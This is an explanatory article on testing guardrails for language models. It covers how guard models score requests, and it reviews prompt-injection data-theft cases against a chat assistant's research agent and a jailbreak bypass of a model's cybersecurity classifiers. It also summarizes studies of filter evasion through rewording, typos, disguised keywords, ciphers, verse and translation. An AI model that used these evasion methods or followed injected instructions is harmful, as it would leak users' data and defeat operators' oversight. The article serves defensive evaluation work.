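# Testing guardrails for language models: why filters miss variants of a known exploit, and how much testing is enough

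## Guardrails, first checks and variants

A guardrail is a filter outside a large language model that blocks or flags harmful requests, answers or actions. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past this training. A guardrail adds a second barrier, and an operator can install or replace it without changing the model. Guardrails are one kind of safeguard; others include trained refusals, usage monitoring and account controls.

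Operators usually test a guardrail before release, but many guardrails pass that first check and then miss the same attack when it is reworded, translated or made part of another task. Knowing what the parts of a guardrail do and what the usual tests measure helps explain why.

### The path of a request

Suppose a bank gives its customers a chat assistant that explains fees and looks up accounts. The assistant must never disclose another customer's data. A customer logs in and asks for her neighbour's account balance.

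Her message first reaches an input filter. If the filter flags it, the system returns a fixed refusal and the main model never processes the message, which also saves the cost of running that model. If the filter lets it through, the main model may still decline because of its training. If the model goes along with the request, it calls a tool, in this case the account lookup, and a check on tool use can stop the call because the account number does not belong to the person logged in. Last comes the output filter, which examines the draft answer before the customer gets it. It is there for cases in which an innocent request leads to a harmful answer, for example when a customer asks for "recent activity" and the lookup returns a stranger's record. Many products have only some of these parts. (A careful bank would also build the lookup so that it returns only the customer's own records, whatever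 the model asks for. The example assumes that it has not.)

Checks on tool use are the newest of these parts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two of them in a coding assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. One scans what the tools return, such as files and web pages, for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and adds a warning for the model when it finds something suspicious. The other is a classifier that judges risky actions before they run, while harmless ones, such as reading a file, skip it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that these checks would replace manual approval as the default on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's own study, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers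 stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters match text against fixed patterns. Most current ones use a guard model, a language model or classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and a guard model built on one can turn that into a score. The system gives it the text *x*, usually with a list of forbidden categories, and compares the probabilities of the two possible labels:

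*s*(*x*) = *p*(unsafe) / (*p*(unsafe) + *p*(safe))

The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks the text if *s*(*x*) is at least *t*. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark for moderation models, describes Meta's Llama Guard as producing this kind of safe-or-unsafe probability, while OpenAI's and Google's moderation services give a separate probability for each category of harm.

Suppose the request for the neighbour's balance scores 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks it. The customer then asks for the same thing more politely, and the new wording scores 0.45, so the filter lets it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block the reworded request, but also some harmless messages that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

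Some guard models give no score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes one that writes "safe" or "unsafe" for the request and, if there is one, for the answer. The software around such a model needs a rule for when the word is missing. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a related model, describes treating a missing verdict as a failure, so the text does not pass.

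Without a score, the operator has to adjust strictness in some other way, and the trade-off remains. The first stage of Anthropic's action classifier answers yes or no under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That sample is small, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the system.

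### A classification of guardrails

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on jailbreak guardrails and sorts the existing designs along six dimensions. The right-hand column applies each dimension to the bank.

| Dimension | Options | In the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention stage | Before, during or after the main model's processing | A filter on the message, on the model's internal signals, or on the draft answer |
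| Technical paradigm | Rules, a statistical model, or a language model | A pattern for account numbers, a small classifier, or a guard model with the bank's policy |
| Safety granularity | Token, sequence or session | Single words, one whole message, or the entire chat |
| Reactiveness | Static or dynamic | The filter judges the message as it stands, or alters it to disarm an attack |
| Applicability | White-box or black-box | The filter needs access to the model's internals, or works on a model that the bank rents from another company |
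| Explainability | With or without reasons | "Unsafe: asks for another customer's balance", or just "unsafe" |

A tester can use the table to guess where a filter is weak. A sequence-level filter judges each message separately, so it may miss a request that a customer spreads over five messages. Some early filters score perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of text is. Wang and colleagues point out that this works only against attacks that contain unreadable strings, so such a filter misses a fluent paraphrase.

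### Exploits and their variants

An exploit is a way of getting a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer might tell the bank's assistant that she is the account holder's daughter and needs the balance to pay a bill, and the assistant might give it to her. When someone reports this exploit, the bank's testers keep her message as their seed, the original test case from which they make others.

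A variant is a changed form of the exploit that reaches the same forbidden result. The customer might call herself a niece, write in Polish, or ask for a letter to the landlord that includes the balance. Variants made by the same kind of change form a variant family, so rewordings are one family and translations another.

A message counts as a variant of the seed only if it produces the same result. If the main model misreads the Polish message and replies with the branch's opening hours, the message is not a variant, even though the filter let it through. A trick that gets the assistant to waive a fee is a different exploit. Testers also need benign counterparts, which are harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. For example, a daughter who asks how to obtain power of attorney over her mother's account uses many of the same words as the seed, but her request is legitimate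 and the filter should let it through.

### Three rates

Suppose the bank tests its input filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. Many papers call it recall, and the remaining 9% is the miss rate or false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

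A filter can have a good pair of numbers overall and still miss most harmful requests in one language. Suppose a test has 900 harmful requests in English and 100 in Polish, and the filter catches 890 of the English ones and 20 of the Polish ones. Its detection rate for the exploit would be 91% overall, but 99% in English and 20% in Polish.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. It depends on the whole system, because an attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the main model complies. If the main model refuses 60 of the 90 requests that the filter missed, 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 3%. Wang and colleagues measure both the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and the share that also draw a harmful answer from the model. An operator who looks only at the second figure may credit the filter with stopping attacks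 that the main model refused. If the bank kept the same filter but switched to a model that complied with every request, all 90 missed requests would succeed and the rate would rise from 3% to 9%.

### The two usual first checks

One common check is a score on public datasets. A comparison from 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, shows what this involves. The firm ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the fifteen models compared, and says that it did the analysis independently. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three open collections:

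- WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts) mixes synthetic and human-written examples.
- ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) comes from real users of a public chatbot, and only about 7% of its prompts are toxic.
- XSTest (450 prompts) sets unsafe prompts beside safe ones that contain alarming words.

The headline figure is an average F1 score, which combines the detection rate (recall) with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. In the bank's table, precision is 910 out of 940, or 97%, and F1 is 0.94. The score depends heavily on the mix of cases. If only 7% of prompts were harmful, as in ToxicChat, a filter that detected the same share of harmful prompts and allowed the same share of safe ones would have an F1 of about 0.79. For this reason, Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed separately, and advises buyers to choose based on which error would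 do their product more harm.

Such a comparison can help rule out weak models, but this one scored only single prompts, not answers, longer conversations or tool calls. A model may do worse on answers than on prompts. On the WildGuard data, NVIDIA reports an F1 of 0.85 for its Nemotron 3.5 model on prompts and 0.77 on answers. The three collections also date from 2023 and 2024, so developers have had time to tune their models to them, and detection rates often drop on newly written prompts. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, an article promoting the ranking of IBM's own models, describes a larger collection from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 40 datasets, some of them in languages other than English.

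More datasets would still not include the bank's rule. The question "What is the balance on this account?" is harmless in itself, and whether the assistant may answer it depends on who is logged in. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark that tested 19 guard models against policies from particular fields, found that many performed unevenly across risk categories and handled domain-specific concerns poorly. In its documentation, NVIDIA tells developers to test further with data from their particular use.

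The other common check is a replay. After the report about the supposed daughter, the bank adjusts its filter, sends the reported message again, and closes the case when the assistant refuses. This tests the bank's own rule, but with only one message. The adjusted filter may recognize little more than the word "daughter". The refusal may also have come from the main model, whose answers vary between runs, in which case the filter is no better than before. One blocked message is too small a sample to show how often the exploit still works.

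Anthropic's work on its action classifier shows what a replay can miss. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Replaying only the known attacks would not have revealed the half that still got through or the new misses the repair introduced.

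## Deployed safeguards that missed a variant

The bank's assistant is invented, but safeguards in two widely used products have failed in similar ways. OpenAI blocked one form of an attack on ChatGPT, and researchers soon got the same result with another form. Outside researchers also got past filters in Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, that had held up in extensive testing. Anthropic then published a success rate for its fix, but only for the technique the researchers had reported.

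### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

If a user connects an email account to ChatGPT, its Deep Research tool can go through the inbox and write a report on what it finds. In June 2025 Radware, a security company, told OpenAI that a prompt injection in an email could make Deep Research send private data to an outside server. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak.

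The data was sent out inside a web address. A website receives the full text of every address a visitor requests, so an address can carry private information along with the destination, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them, even when instructed to add something. This stopped ShadowLeak, which relied on adding stolen data to a link. Neither company describes how OpenAI tested the fix, so it is unclear whether the testers tried other ways of getting data out. Replaying the original email would presumably have shown no leak.

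In September 2025 Radware reported a variant, ZombieAgent, that again sent private data to the attacker's server. It did this without changing any link, so it never triggered the new restriction. Radware also bypassed separate limits on ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes between chats, so planted instructions could stay active in later conversations.

The first repair targeted changes to links, the step ShadowLeak happened to use. But the harm was the transfer of private data to a stranger, which could happen in other ways. A bank filter that recognized only the word "daughter" would have the same weakness.

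Published accounts differ on some of the dates. The table gives the order that fits them best.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws |
| 19 June | Radware adds a more reliable version of the attack |
| Early August | OpenAI fixes ShadowLeak without telling Radware |
| 3 September | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw and marks it as resolved |
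| 18 September | Radware makes ShadowLeak public |
| 26 September | Radware reports ZombieAgent |
| 29 September | Radware adds a stronger version of the attack |
| 16 December | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware makes ZombieAgent public |
| 28 January 2026 | OpenAI describes a wider rule for opening links |

The sources disagree mainly about when OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. Radware's (2025) press release mentions only 3 September, when OpenAI told Radware about the repair. *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, in The Record, reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw by early August. These accounts can both be right, since the timeline reproduced in Paganini's *ShadowLeak* has OpenAI making the repair in early August and not telling Radware until September. Radware and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers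 Take Over ChatGPT* both say that OpenAI fixed the variant, ZombieAgent, on 16 December. OpenAI had received the report of ZombieAgent 23 days after telling Radware about the first repair, and took another 81 days to fix it.

Accounts also differ on whether criminals used ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak outside its own research. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that thefts occurred before the December fix. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the attacks in Radware's technical account are the company's own demonstrations. Radware's press release on ZombieAgent (2026) quotes an executive who said, without naming a case, that attackers were already exploiting blind spots of this kind.

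### OpenAI's wider rule for links

The rule OpenAI described in January 2026 covers much more than changes to a link. ChatGPT may open a link automatically only if its exact address is in an index of addresses that an OpenAI web crawler has found on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, and an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning first.

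OpenAI says the mechanism is meant to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party. This targets the harm much more directly than a ban on editing links does. The company had also considered a list of trusted websites, but found it too weak, because a trusted site can forward a visitor somewhere else, and too strict, because people visit far more sites than the list would hold. OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms teach users to click through warnings without reading them.

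The wider rule can trigger warnings about ordinary pages that are missing from the index. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. It claims protection only against leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or another prompt injection.

The dates do not establish that OpenAI introduced this rule because of ZombieAgent. OpenAI's article neither mentions ZombieAgent nor says when the rule took effect, and Radware does not say what changed on 16 December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog whose author reported a similar leak to OpenAI in 2023, dates the first version of the link check to December 2023 and a stronger one to about August 2025, both before Radware reported ZombieAgent. According to the post, OpenAI had left the early check out of some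 of its apps. Perhaps the stronger rule existed by September 2025 but did not yet cover the features that ZombieAgent used, in which case the December repair may have extended it to more of the product.

### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anthropic considers the first, Claude Mythos 5, better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and released it to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It released the second, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. The main ones are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects. When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user.

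Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A bypass that only lets through requests in this margin should do little damage, because the dangerous requests are still blocked. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The testing before launch went well beyond a public dataset or a replay. Anthropic reports these results:

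- A bug bounty, which rewards outside researchers for the weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a single one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.
- Other outside testers also found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round.
- One outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether the partner sent them plainly or combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.
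- An automated attacker tried to complete short hacking tasks over as many as 400 turns of conversation, going back or starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The evidence supports some confidence, but much of it concerns universal jailbreaks. Participants in a bounty can fail to find a universal jailbreak and still find narrow bypasses that work for a single kind of task. The 30 techniques were already public, and the partner used them only in single requests. In Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, cautions that claims of jailbreak resistance describe one moment in time.

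### The bypass and the suspension

The bypass came to light within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would normally have blocked this kind of work. It does not say whether the researchers had changed the wording, the task or something else, so it is impossible to tell which variant family the bypass belongs to or how closely it resembled anything testers had tried before launch.

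The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June placed export controls on both models. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. Customers were without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, longer than the two weeks given in the title of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

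### The new classifier and its 99%

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a better classifier against the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic published no figure for variants, either in the announcement or in the longer post about the safeguards that followed. The announcement also doesn't include how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how much those attempts differed. A buyer could learn a good deal about paraphrases from the figure if testers reworded Amazon's prompt in hundreds of ways, but little about anything beyond the original prompt if they ran nearly the same one each time.

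The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. According to The Decoder, users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. A programmer who triggers the classifier still gets an answer, but it comes from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in the middle of a task.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the user may still get much the same result from the replacement, Opus 4.8, unless it declines. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code as Fable 5 had for Amazon. The new classifier therefore matters mainly if the technique, or a variant of it, would also work on harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do. A figure for variants on such tasks would show how much protection the classifier has added,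 but it is missing.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic regards it as minor. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. The bypass, in its view, reached only into the safety margin and gave access to routine defensive work. (The severity scale that Anthropic has since proposed gives a jailbreak its lowest rating if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools.)

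This is a good argument about the output Amazon obtained, because an attacker gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into work that a cheaper model does on request. It is a weaker argument about the technique, because success on an easy task doesn't show whether the same prompt would have worked on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it doesn't describe any attempts to use it on harder tasks.

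The demonstration code also fits the word "minor" less well than the list of vulnerabilities does. In its post on the safeguards, Anthropic says the classifiers may allow a search for vulnerabilities if other models could find them too. It makes no such exception for exploits. It lists exploit development among the high-risk activities to block and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Whether a short demonstration counts as exploit development is debatable.

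The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but it does not describe the tests or their results.

One critic, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in such findings. It wrote during the suspension that it already had eleven jailbreaks, and argued that the number of unpublicized bypasses measures a model's resilience better than the one that makes the news. But that number means little unless we know what each bypass unlocked. A single way to get working attack software would be more serious than eleven ways to get help with routine debugging. Still, if other bypasses existed, training a classifier on Amazon's technique would not necessarily have blocked them.

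Some reported bypasses turn out to be insignificant. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, describes another researcher's claim, which Anthropic disputed. The company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic does expect people to find real jailbreaks, and it has opened a programme for researchers to submit them.

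### Variants of repaired flaws in ordinary software

Ordinary software had this problem long before language models did. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the developer has a fix ready. Stone (2022), a member of the team, reviewed the 18 zero-days disclosed in 2022 up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of them were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021.

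The share for all of 2022 was somewhat lower, at 17 out of 41 (41%), according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. Stone (2022) gives 25% for 2020 in an article about a flaw in Apple's Safari browser.

The repairs had failed for different reasons. In one Windows case and one in Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is based, developers had blocked the route that the reported attack took. They had left the underlying flaw in place, and attackers reached it by another route. In an iOS case, the repair checked that a value was not too large but did not check that it was not too small. Safari's developers did fix their flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 brought it back, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. (Project Zero counts such a return as a variant. Under the definition used here it would be the same exploit, working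 again because a later version had lost the repair.)

As in the Windows and Chromium cases, OpenAI's first repair closed the demonstrated route but left another open. Stone thinks at least half of the cases from early 2022 were preventable. Her remedy starts with finding the root cause, so that the patch removes the flaw instead of only blocking the reported attack. Repairing a guardrail takes other steps too, but finding the root cause works fairly well for a rule about links, because engineers can list the ways data might leave the system and check whether the rule covers them.

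A trained classifier such as the one in Fable 5 is harder to check than ordinary code, where a programmer can read the faulty line and see which inputs will trigger it. The classifier's verdict depends on a very large number of learned values, and no single line of code sets the border between what it blocks and what it lets through. Developers can add examples and retrain it, but they have to try variants to find out which ones the retraining has covered.

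### How often variants get through

An operator cannot work out from these cases how often a variant gets past a safeguard. Project Zero's figures give the share of exploited flaws that were variants of old ones, not the share of patches that failed. Suppose developers had patched 2,000 flaws in earlier years and 17 of them came back in a new form. Fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed, yet variants would still make up 17 of the year's 41 exploited flaws.

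There is even less to count in the two AI cases. Each is known because someone got past the safeguard, reported it and saw the result published. Radware does not say how many other ideas its researchers tried against OpenAI's restriction before one worked. The published story would be the same whether they tried four ideas and the restriction stopped three (75%), or they tried 400 and it stopped 399 (99.75%). The 1,000 hours of bounty work on Fable 5 measure effort, and Anthropic's launch announcement does not give the number of different attacks the researchers made in that time or the number of narrow ones that succeeded.

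The published cases leave out variants that the safeguards blocked and some that they missed. A criminal who finds a working variant has good reason not to disclose it, so a lack of reports does not mean that a safeguard works. To estimate a detection rate, testers have to choose a set of variants before they know which ones work, run all of them, and record which ones the guardrail blocks and which it misses.

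## How changes of wording and language affect detection

Several research groups have measured how often a guardrail's verdict changes when they alter the wording, spelling or language of requests or answers. They mostly tested guard models that anyone can download. Almost every change they tried lowered detection, but the size of the drop varies greatly, and some of the largest drops are partly due to how the researchers built the test.

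Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of 18 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* and found that results depended heavily on the style of jailbreak. They attributed this to the narrow range of jailbreaks that developers had used to build the defences. On attacks unlike the training examples, simple baseline filters could perform about as well as many of the more elaborate defences. The studies below, all from 2025, do not cover newer guard models such as Nemotron 3.5, and only the one on Southeast Asian languages includes commercial moderation services.

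### New prompts in place of public ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young publishes this comparison for nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

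For some models, these percentages exaggerate the loss of detection because they cover both harmful and harmless prompts, and the public set had a larger share of harmless ones (38%, compared with 7% in the new set). A filter that lets almost everything through classifies nearly all harmless prompts correctly, so it scores much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

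The table gives detection rates for harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's overall figures. The rates are ranges because Young does not report how each model judged the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Guard model | Correct verdicts, public set | Correct verdicts, new set | Detection rate, public set | Detection rate, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
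| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's drop of 26 points almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it caught about a fifth of them in both the public set and the new one. The three strongest models, however, detected a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts. Young puts the margin of error for the new set at about 8 points either way, which is much too small to explain their losses.

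The entries in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The published accuracies fit a set of 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless, so the mistake is probably in the table and not in the tests.

A bigger problem is that the new prompts were also subtler than the public ones. Most of the public prompts ask bluntly for something harmful, such as malware, while Young wrote most of the new ones to sound like ordinary business, research or customer service requests. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a filter misses the new prompts because they are new or because they are subtle. Separating these causes would require new prompts as blunt as the public ones. The new set included ten openly dangerous requests, but Young's breakdown of errors by category omits them.

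Some of the labels are also doubtful. The prompts that Young scored as harmful include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The refund might break a shop's rules, but a guard model with a general list of harms has no reason to flag the request. Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the labels, which means they applied the same standard, but the guard models may use a different one.

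Finally, some errors occurred without a "safe" verdict. Two of the guard models answered the request instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. For one of them, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, Young reports 49.9% accuracy on harmful prompts but says it allowed only 12.5% of them. Apparently the software found no clear verdict in most of the remaining errors. An operator who blocks any request without a clear verdict would have blocked those too.

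### Rewording an answer

Young compared different prompts, so the results do not show how rewording the same text affects detection. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested the effect of rewording, using answers instead of requests. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from a hate-speech dataset and reword each answer in several ways. The same model then discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning, and six guard models scored the rest.

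Pinneri and Louizos count a flip when at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original answer. They sort the original answers by confidence. On the scale used earlier, where a high score *s*(*x*) means unsafe, a confident "unsafe" verdict has a score of at least 0.75 and a confident "safe" verdict at most 0.25. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates among the six models. The unusual styles were Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

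| Original verdict | Ordinary paraphrases | Unusual styles | Unusual styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 36–75% | 20–85% | 17–37% |
| Uncertain | 24–83% | 69–91% | 56–82% |
| Confidently safe | 0.06–0.8% | 6–49% | 4–30% |

Ordinary rewording thus reversed between a third and three quarters of the confident "unsafe" verdicts, but fewer than 1% of the confident "safe" ones. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many answers these rates are based on, but there were probably far fewer "unsafe" verdicts than "safe" ones. A rate of 0.06% for "safe" verdicts requires more than 1,500 answers, whereas the lowest rate for "unsafe" verdicts, 35.71%, could come from 5 reversals among 14 answers or 50 among 140. With only 14 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

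The flip rate is also higher than the chance that any single paraphrase causes a flip, because an answer counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips. Adding paraphrases can therefore only raise the rate.

The study measures whether verdicts agree, not whether they are correct, so a flip may mean that the paraphrase got the right verdict where the original did not. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is ordinary security advice. When Pinneri and Louizos checked the judging model on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but also rejected most of the true paraphrases.

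Llama Guard 3 8B gave an unsafe score of 0.74 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society, but only 0.13 to a paraphrase that recommended the same thing for their "protection".

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. With ordinary paraphrases, the average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 1 to 3 points for five models and barely changed for the sixth. Using the paraphrases' average score as the training target often made verdicts even more stable, but largely because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos prefer a method that picks a more cautious target when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest.

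The benefit carried over only partly to styles that were absent from the training. All six models reversed fewer confident "unsafe" verdicts after the training, but three reversed more "safe" ones, with Granite Guardian 3.1 8B going from 19% to 27%. If the original answers were harmless, the additional reversals are false alarms.

### Typos, disguised words, ciphers and hints

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models on 100 harmful English requests, which they altered in four ways. They misspelled the keywords, disguised them (for instance by breaking them up), put the whole request into a cipher, or replaced plain language with veiled expressions such as euphemisms and hints. Thirteen of the models were guard models, and the other two were Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with two different sets of moderation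 instructions.

Averaging their published results over the 15 models gives these miss rates:

| Change | Forms tried | Misses with the most effective form | Misses if any form counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | – |
| Typos | 5 | 20% | 31% |
| Disguised keywords | 6 | 28% | 42% |
| Ciphers | 3 | 82% | 92% |
| Veiled expressions | 1 | 30% | 30% |

Changes that come in more forms look more effective in the last column, because an attacker who can try six disguises has six chances to get a request through. With one attempt each, veiled expressions reduced detection slightly more than the most effective disguise. They are also the hardest to produce in bulk. Bassani and Sanchez wrote theirs by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

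The averages hide large differences between models. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of February 2025. It missed 1% of the unaltered requests, but 20% of those with typos and 32% of those with disguised keywords (the article's text gives 30%), counting a request as missed if any altered form got through. It also missed 32% of the veiled requests. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B did much better on typos, disguised keywords and veiled requests, missing 5%, 4% and 6% respectively.

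Part of that advantage came from flagging odd-looking text regardless of its content. Bassani and Sanchez made the same changes, apart from veiled language, to 100 harmless requests. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged 1% of the harmless requests in their original form, up to 27% with typos and 92% with one type of disguise. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged at most 2% of those with typos. Without the harmless requests, Granite Guardian would have seemed to recognise harmful requests despite almost any misspelling.

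Bassani and Sanchez warn that a guard model that did well in this study may still miss subtler harmful requests, because the ones they used were blatant. They also tested the guard models without a main model behind them, so some of the altered requests might have drawn a refusal or a useless answer from a main model, in which case they would not count as variants.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) examined another change of style and found that major models complied with harmful requests more often when these were in verse than in prose. The study covers 25 models, although The Indian Express gives the number as 31.

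### Other languages and local norms

To test a filter in another language, researchers often run an English dataset through machine translation. This can produce text that nobody would write, and it leaves out harms that English speakers did not think of. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, relied on native speakers instead. Their benchmark covers Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and pairs every item with an English version. It has three parts:

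- The general part contains 600 prompts and answers from existing English benchmarks. Speakers of each language corrected a machine translation and made it sound natural.
- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about local topics.
- The content-generation part asks for texts that encourage or excuse things people in a particular country should not do. Local annotators decided whether each request and answer was safe, harmful or "sensitive", meaning that it might offend or that they could not agree.

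Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial moderation services, and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows the precision at each detection rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. A perfect filter scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores about the percentage of harmful items in the set.

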